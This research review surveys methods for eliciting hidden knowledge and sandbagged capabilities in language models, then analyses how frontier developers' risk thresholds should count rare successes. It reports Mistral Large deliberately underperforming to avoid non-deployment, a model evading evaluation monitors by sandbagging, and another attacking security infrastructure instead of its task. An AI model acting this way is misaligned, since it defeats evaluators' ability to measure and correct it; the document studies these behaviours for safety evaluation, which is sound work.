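A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that recognises right answers, researchers give the model many questions, each with a proposed answer, record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h, and label each answer right or wrong. Training finds weights w and a constant b that make σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones, where σ is the S-shaped curve from the test-taking formula. If the probe also works on facts outside its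 training data, the activations must contain some information about whether an answer is right.

The model may not use the information that a probe finds. The probe is a separate program, and the later layers that determine the next token may compute something quite different. The probe also needs an answer to judge, so its success may show only that the model can recognise a correct answer, not that it can produce one. A person may recognise a name on a list without being able to recall it, and telling a working exploit from a broken one is much easier than writing one.

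A probe can also learn to detect something other than correctness. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this might happen. If the wrong answers in the training data are ones the model would hardly ever give, the probe may learn to detect likely answers rather than right ones. If all the answers are the model's own, most right ones come from questions it can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe may learn only to separate those two kinds of question. They therefore used only questions the model answered correctly at temperature zero, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature.

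### Facts a model never states

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by ranking. They list plausible answers to a question, score each one using the model, and form every possible pair of a right answer and a wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that scoring method, is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities. The study tested three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says the answer is correct when asked. An internal score can use activations, and the study's came from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

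One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
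| Asking whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another model to label them right or wrong. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, so an ordinary question can recover some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers.

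For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this even though the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. By their counts, questions about spouses averaged more than 200 different candidate answers, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

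The probe may have learned partly to recognise how the dataset writes names, which could explain part of the result. All the right answers in the probe's training data matched the dataset's wording exactly, and so did the answers that the researchers added.

The finding also depends on the prompt, which told the model to reply with only the answer. A run of 1,000 failures puts the success rate below about 0.3%, but only under the same conditions. Gekhman and colleagues say that a carefully written prompt might do much better.

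The researchers also measured how useful the hidden knowledge was. At temperature zero, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%, but that requires knowing the right answer in advance.

### Supplying the first token

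*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that apparent latent knowledge may be recall that depends on context. A model recalls a fact more easily when the question resembles the text in which it learned the fact. For example, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", but can recognise the right answer.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested how small a reminder a model needs to produce the right answer. They started the model's reply with the first token of that answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. They excluded one-token answers, because the hint would have been the whole answer.

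The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong. With Llama-3.1-70B, for example, it corrected 46.7% of errors and made 4.2% of correct answers wrong. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 23 percentage points on average. A plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy in the Llama-3.1 models that Sok and colleagues checked.

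These controls show that the token has to be the right one, but not that the model already contained the fact. Anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on four models. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities, and began with tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability. They ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely first tokens.

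If the hint worked only by narrowing the options, the model should have been equally confident after either token. Instead, it was more confident continuing from the right one in 60% to 67% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the models always favoured the right token when they knew the fact and otherwise favoured each token equally often, they knew the fact for between a fifth and a third of these questions. So the models have some hidden knowledge, but the proportion of errors that the hint corrects probably overstates how much.

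Ordinary elicitation also recovered many of the facts. When Llama-3.1-8B could reason before answering and had 16 attempts, it got at least one right answer for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected. The 70-billion-parameter version did so for 62%. Some of the facts that never appeared in 1,000 short answers in the earlier study might therefore have appeared if the models had been able to reason first.

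Finding the right start without knowing the answer is harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters for each question and keep the answer it was most confident about. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of these answers was right, but the model was usually more confident in the wrong answer it would have given anyway.

### Adding noise to the weights

Other researchers alter the model instead of giving it hints. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random numbers to a model's weights. This should make an ordinary model perform worse. In an underperforming model, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it does much harm to the underlying ability, so the score rises.

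The experiments tested 100 strengths of noise with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The models ranged from small open ones such as Phi-3-mini to Mistral Large (about 120 billion parameters). Some were told to do badly, and others were locked with a password. The tasks were mostly multiple-choice questions, along with school mathematics problems that required written reasoning.

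The best scores of underperforming models were between 1.18 and 10.3 times their original scores. To check for false positives, Tice and colleagues ran the same procedure on models that were not underperforming and got ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Slight improvements like these are expected, because the best of 500 noisy versions will often beat the original by luck. The gap between 1.14 and 1.18 is narrow, but a classifier based on the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it was not trained on.

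In the most interesting case, Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. While looking through files for a mathematics test, it found a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved only two-thirds of the 30 problems, and in its written reasoning it mentioned the need to stay below the threshold. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

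Later results have been mixed. In 2026, one group found that adding noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models, and another found effects ranging from a 29-point gain to a slight loss on a general test. An improvement under noise is therefore useful evidence of a hidden capability, but a lack of improvement is very weak evidence against one.

### Setting an activation to its honest value

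The study of eleven locked models is Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, from August 2026. Their method makes a targeted change to the activations:

1. Record the activations on about 40 questions, once when the model answers honestly and once when it underperforms. With a password-locked model, this means running it with and without the password.
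2. At each layer, subtract the average underperforming activation from the average honest one. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1.
3. Measure how far the honest activations lie along v, on average. Call this value t.
4. Select a few layers, usually five, where the change brings the model's answers closest to its honest ones.
5. On new questions, replace each activation h at those layers with h − (h·v)v + tv, which sets its position along v to t and leaves everything else alone.

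*The Elicitation Game* found that activation steering failed on password-locked models. Its method added a fixed amount to the activations instead of setting them to a value. Le and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state lay at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moves it only 29% of the way, so it usually left the model locked.

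The main test used multiple-choice school science questions. The table shows how much of the hidden performance each method recovered in four of the eleven models.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the value to zero | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |

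Across all eleven models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), grafting recovered 94% to 101% and fine-tuning 90% to 103%. As controls, Le and colleagues set the activations along a random direction, which recovered almost nothing, and grafted models that were answering honestly, which did no harm. Their main controls don't include a model that lacked the skill. However, grafting writes the same few numbers for every question, so it can't be supplying the answers. A large gain from grafting is therefore better evidence that the model already had the ability than the same gain from fine-tuning, which might have taught the model something.

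Grafting also recovered 92% to 105% on programming tasks in three models that specialise in code. In a general model it recovered only 39%, and made the model noticeably worse when it had the password. Grafting failed against a stronger defence called circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations whenever the password is missing. On one released model with this defence, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real figure was 35%.

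The biggest obstacle is that testers need examples of the model performing honestly to know which direction to look for. These examples can come from a harmless subject. Le and colleagues found a direction using school science questions that also unlocked hazardous biology capabilities. But the examples have to involve the same kind of underperformance. A direction from models that were following instructions to do badly recovered about 0% of the lost performance in password-locked models. Le and colleagues also used the direction as a probe for sandbagging. It separated honest from underperforming runs almost perfectly on a new subject, but did no better than chance on a new kind of sandbagging.

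### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that change most when it underperforms. They studied attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on 400 MMLU questions, first with a prompt to answer correctly and then with one that rewarded wrong answers. For each prompt, they measured how closely the outputs of every pair of heads varied together and counted the top quarter of pairs as connected.

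Heads fall into groups with many connections inside them. Niyigaba and colleagues used four methods to find these groups, and with every method, the connections within groups became sparser when the models underperformed. Merely rewording the honest prompt had a smaller effect. The researchers then picked the heads that had lost the most connections within their group and set their output to zero just before the model answered.

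Switching off these heads recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads, heads from the same layers, or heads with similar numbers of connections. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered their scores by at most 1.25 percentage points. The benefit varied widely. With five worked examples in the prompt, switching off the heads raised Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score from 20% to 47%, but raised Mistral-24B's only from 16% to 19%. Mistral-24B scored higher than that with neither the examples nor the intervention.

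Niyigaba and colleagues also used correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to the selected heads. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 52% with this method, compared with 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did far better in the study by Le and colleagues, possibly because their demonstrations were more similar to the test. But the two Mistral models scored 58% and 51% with just five worked examples in an ordinary prompt, so a tester would have gained little from examining their internals.

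### From short answers to long tasks

Nearly all of these results concern a name, a letter or a number, but an exploit or a laboratory protocol may run to thousands of tokens, with many possible points of error. A first-token hint helps less even on much shorter answers. It raised accuracy by only 2 to 12 percentage points when the answer had five or more tokens. Le and colleagues found a similar limit after using reinforcement learning to make a model underperform. Grafting worked if the model answered in a single token, but when training had spread the underperformance over a longer answer, grafting failed in three of four runs unless it also damaged the model's writing.

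The interventions also work only if something is suppressing the ability. Researchers had told or trained most of these models to underperform, so the ability was intact and one mechanism was holding it back. Many rare capabilities have no such mechanism to switch off. For example, model B might write a working exploit in only 1% of attempts because the task is nearly too hard for it. Mistral Large is closer to a natural case, but its hidden ability was school mathematics, which anyone could have found by leaving out the note.

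No one has yet used these methods to find an unknown ability to do a long, dangerous task. For now, a probe that responds to correct steps in such a task would be a reason to try harder to elicit the ability. If an intervention then led the model to complete the task, testers could check the result as they would any other success.

### Zero observed frequency on the three views

The dispositional view treats recognising an answer and stating it as different capabilities. A model that ranks the right answer first when checking a list can recognise that answer, but it may not be able to state it, because that requires some set of conditions under which it reliably does so. A first-token hint is a doubtful condition because it gives away part of the answer. Grafting is a better candidate. It leaves the weights unchanged, so evaluators could treat it as a background condition under Harding and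 Sharadin's rule for separating a model from its conditions. A locked model that answers correctly after grafting would then have the capability to state the answer, even if nobody found the password.

If risk is judged by how often a capability appears in use, knowledge that a model never displays adds nothing to expected harm. But a model that never succeeds in a test may still succeed in use, for example if users let it reason before answering and the testers did not.

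If the answer depends on who can bring the capability out, it depends mostly on their access to the model. People who can only send prompts to a closed model can't read or change its activations. If the service lets them write the start of a reply, they could try many first characters, but they would need their own way to check the answers because the model's confidence is a poor guide. Someone with the weights could use any of these methods, but would probably fine-tune the model instead, since that worked about as well as grafting and needs no password. Hidden recognition would help them mainly when there are few options. A probe might pick the right one of 50 settings for a machine, but nobody could list every possible exploit for the probe to judge.

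## How gating thresholds should count rare successes

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether the model's record of successes and failures puts it over a gating threshold. If the model completed a dangerous task once in 20 attempts, one sensible rule can place it well below the threshold and another well above. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish thresholds, but their definitions leave most of this choice to the company's judgement.

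### What Anthropic's thresholds specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates.

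Both definitions name an actor, but neither gives a success rate, a number of attempts or an amount of elicitation. "Significantly help" could describe a model that gives some help every time or one that gives complete help once in 50 attempts. CB-2 requires more reliability, because the specialist's work includes verifying and validating the design. If one design in 100 were good, the model would not replace the specialist unless the team could tell which one it was.

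A third threshold, for automated research, comes closer to a numerical rule. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This cost limit implies a minimum success rate. If an attempt costs a twentieth of what a researcher would cost for the same job, and checking is free, the model could fail 99 times in 100 and still cost five times as much as the researcher.

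Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had more numbers. It mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both and instead required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

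Anthropic also admitted at the time that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers). It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, but an evaluation without best-of-N is especially likely to miss rare successes.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force by May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it gave no number for that margin. The current version calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

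Any number would have been somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic kept to it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February 2026 rewrite, makes the related criticism that the company's new Risk Reports make it more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. Even so, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

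### When Anthropic cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic has sometimes treated doubt as a reason to add safeguards. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give enough help with weapons to require its ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. These safeguards include filters against misuse, access controls and protection against theft of the weights.

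In February 2026, Anthropic faced similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research. It judged that the model had not, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on this judgement.

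The chemical and biological decisions have also become less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can do this and still fall short of CB-2, because helping a team is easier than replacing a specialist the team lacks.

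The threshold's wording therefore matters, and Anthropic had recently changed it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older definition focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one, in force since 26 May, requires that a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a few very good answers among many bad ones would count for more under the older definition, because an expert-backed team could discard the bad ones.

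A model that reaches a threshold may still be released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI places models at "High" or "Critical" levels under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

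Neither condition specifies a success rate. The first requires breadth, since one exploit in one program would not be enough. But a model that works without human intervention can retry and check its own work, so it might meet the condition even if most of its attempts failed.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. The evidence was a few days of preliminary internal evaluations and the views of experts. Before reaching a firm conclusion, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

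On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical and gave more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

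Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

OpenAI does not report how many attempts these exploits took. The number hardly matters for showing that Astra can write such exploits, because a working chain, like a completed 32-step network attack, is too complicated to be a lucky guess. It matters more for the claim about "many" systems. The published examples concern browsers and an operating system, so that claim depends partly on OpenAI's judgement that Astra would do as well on other systems.

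OpenAI does count attempts when it tests resistance to jailbreaks. One test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This is much stricter than an average. On a separate set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the model would withstand 20 attempts only 17% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so this calculation only illustrates how much the counting rule matters.

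It would make sense to apply the same budget to capabilities. An attacker who can try a jailbreak 100 times can probably also ask for an exploit 100 times once a jailbreak works.

### Three rules for one success in 20 attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 independent attempts. The average success rate, 5%, is a natural measure for a developer who cares how often a single attempt will succeed.

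Another rule uses pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the true success rate is 5% per attempt, pass@100 is 99.4%. This rule is appropriate when an attacker can make 100 attempts and recognise a success.

The developer could instead use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, which is about 25%. This is roughly the highest rate at which the observed result would not be very surprising. By this measure, the model would exceed a 10% threshold even though its average success rate is below 10%.

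The 99.4% figure assumes that the true success rate is exactly 5%, so it is less precise than it looks. The confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.13% to 25%. The chance of success within 100 attempts would be 12% at the lower end and practically certain at the upper end.

More testing affects the rules differently:

| Result | Average rate | Chance within 100 attempts at that rate | Upper 95% limit on the rate |
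|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 99.4% | 25% |
| 10 in 200 | 5% | 99.4% | 9% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 5% | 99.4% | 6.5% |

The top row shows a serious weakness of the first two rules. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts, and both rules would then make it look completely safe. The upper limit would still be 17%, because 20 failures are weak evidence.

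The upper limit also gives developers a reason to test more. If the true rate is 5%, a developer who wants to show that it is below 10% will probably need a few hundred attempts. If the threshold applied to the average instead, a developer who saw no successes in 20 attempts would gain nothing by making more.

A developer can also combine these two approaches by estimating how many attempts a plausible actor could make, then using the upper limit on the success rate to calculate that actor's chance of success. This rule is the most cautious of those considered here, and it needs by far the most testing.

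### How many failures it takes

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that an attacker making 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. For that to be true, the success rate p must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^1000 < 0.05,

which means p has to be below about 1 in 19,500. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs n tests without a success, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Combining the two gives

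n = 1,000 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95),

or about 58,400 tests. A single success would raise the requirement to about 92,500 tests, counting the one that succeeded.

In general, if the attacker can make k attempts and the developer will accept a chance r of at least one success, the number of tests without a success is

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

For r = 5%, a developer has to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker it wants to guard against. Accepting a 50% chance would reduce the multiple to about 4, while insisting on 1% would raise it to about 298. Making that many attempts may be feasible for a short programming task, but not for a long simulated network attack.

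Even 58,400 failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something if an attacker has a better prompt or tool than the testers had, or if the model underperforms in tests. When OpenAI gave Astra the task of evading its monitors, it found that the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught.

Similar caution applies to tests of a model's tendencies. OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the limitations in Astra's system card, noting that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

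Rare-event methods can estimate some small rates with far fewer samples, but researchers have not yet shown that these methods work for difficult agent tasks. For those tasks, a developer claiming that a model is safe needs other evidence, such as failed attempts to fine-tune the model to do them or proof that safeguards would stop an attacker.

### A threshold based on a forecast

A safety margin can allow for improvements in the next model as well as errors in testing the current one. Rare successes help in setting this margin because small improvements in each step of a long task can make them common. Anthropic's automated-research threshold explicitly allows for future progress. It covers the replacement of all the company's researchers, and also a doubling in the rate of AI progress that the company observes or expects, if automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause of the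 doubling.

In November 2026, this led Anthropic to make two different statements within two days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

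METR, an outside reviewer with access to private company data, had already said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's. Still, if the threshold is a doubling, the company would be right at it under a rule that uses the best estimate and well past it under a rule that uses the upper limit. The decision would depend on the counting rule here too, even though the quantity is a rate of progress and not a success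 rate.

### The costs of strict and lax rules

A strict rule might treat a threshold as reached after any confirmed success, or whenever testers cannot rule out a high enough success rate. Such a rule is useful mainly because missing a dangerous capability can be far worse than restricting a harmless model. A 5% success rate would hardly slow down an attacker who can easily retry and automatically check the results.

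One way to compare the two errors is to let q be the probability that the model is hazardous, L the loss from releasing a hazardous model without safeguards, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. The expected loss from release is qL, and the expected cost of needless restriction is (1 − q)C. Restriction is the better choice when

q > C / (C + L).

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model once q exceeds 1%. If a less burdensome safeguard reduces C to a tenth of its value, this threshold falls to about 0.1%. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the restriction removes all the harm. Nobody knows L very well either, but the formula shows why a strict rule is easier to defend when reaching the threshold leads to extra safeguards than when it leads to a ban.

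OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that don't appear to involve security. At first, only a small group of testers would get access for advanced security work. Restrictions like these would help an attack succeed if they delayed the discovery of the flaw it exploited.

A strict rule also catches models by mistake. Suppose a developer runs 50 tests of 1,000 attempts each, and the graders wrongly record a success once in 10,000 attempts. A model with no dangerous ability would have a 99.3% chance of at least one recorded success. Carefully checking each recorded success would remove many of these mistakes, but with enough attempts a modest model may also actually succeed by luck.

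If every new model crosses a threshold, crossing it no longer helps a developer decide which models need the most protection. Developers might then apply the same safeguards to every model, which wastes effort on weaker ones, or treat the threshold as a formality. They can avoid both problems by using that threshold to justify a basic level of protection and setting a higher threshold for more dangerous models.

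A rule that counts any success can also discourage thorough testing. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000. A developer that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could stop early. The upper-limit rule encourages thorough testing, so a strict rule would work better if it included both a minimum number of attempts and an upper limit.

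Another objection, made by Anthropic, is that if one company pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its policy commits it to delay in only a few situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it can still pause in others. This objection is reasonable against a strict rule that binds one company, but much less so against one that binds them all. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

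A lax rule leaves more models available to ordinary users, and companies may find it easier to follow. But it makes the first clear evidence of danger more likely to come from an attack.

### Fitting the rule to the harm

A single cutoff would be too strict for some harms and too lax for others. Developers could use the formula for k and r to vary the cutoff by harm. They would treat a threshold as reached unless they could show, with 95% confidence, that a plausible actor's chance of success in k attempts is below r.

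The severity of the harm would mainly determine r, since a chance of success that is tolerable for minor fraud would be far too high for a pandemic. The actor's ability to check results would largely determine k. It is close to 1 for an actor who can't check them, and may run into the thousands for one with an automatic check and enough money.

Reversibility affects both numbers. A company that hosts its model may be able to cut an attacker off after a few attempts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases a model's weights. For published weights, k should therefore be larger and r smaller.

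The following figures are only illustrative:

| Case | k | r | Highest acceptable success rate | Tests needed without a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm, hosted model, user cannot check results | 1 | 20% | 20% | 14 |
| Serious harm, hosted model, automatic check, account closed after 20 attempts | 20 | 10% | 0.53% | 569 |
| Extreme harm, hosted model, each check requires a laboratory experiment | 5 | 1% | 0.20% | 1,491 |
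| Serious harm, published weights, automatic check | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million | about 3 million |

One success in 20 would probably be acceptable in the first case, though 20 attempts are too few to be sure. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 22%, so the developer would need a few more failed attempts to bring it below 20%. In the other three cases, one success in 20 would clearly reach the threshold, because even the average rate is far above the acceptable one.

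No developer could run 1,491 laboratory experiments to clear a model in the third case. Developers would have to use written tests and expert judgement, which can't show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.2%. Under this rule, they would often add safeguards because they could not rule the capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Published weights are harder to handle because people can easily remove the safeguards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend testing for the worst misuse before release, including misuse by people who deliberately retrain the model to cause harm. If the retrained model succeeds even occasionally at a task with an automatic check, the last row suggests withholding the weights. If it never succeeds, the developer still can't meet the standard through repeated testing alone and has to decide how much to trust the other evidence.

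A company could abuse the choice of k and r. After seeing one success in 20, it could decide that attackers would make only one attempt and that a 25% chance of success was acceptable. To prevent this, it would have to publish both numbers and its reasons before testing, and let outside reviewers question them.
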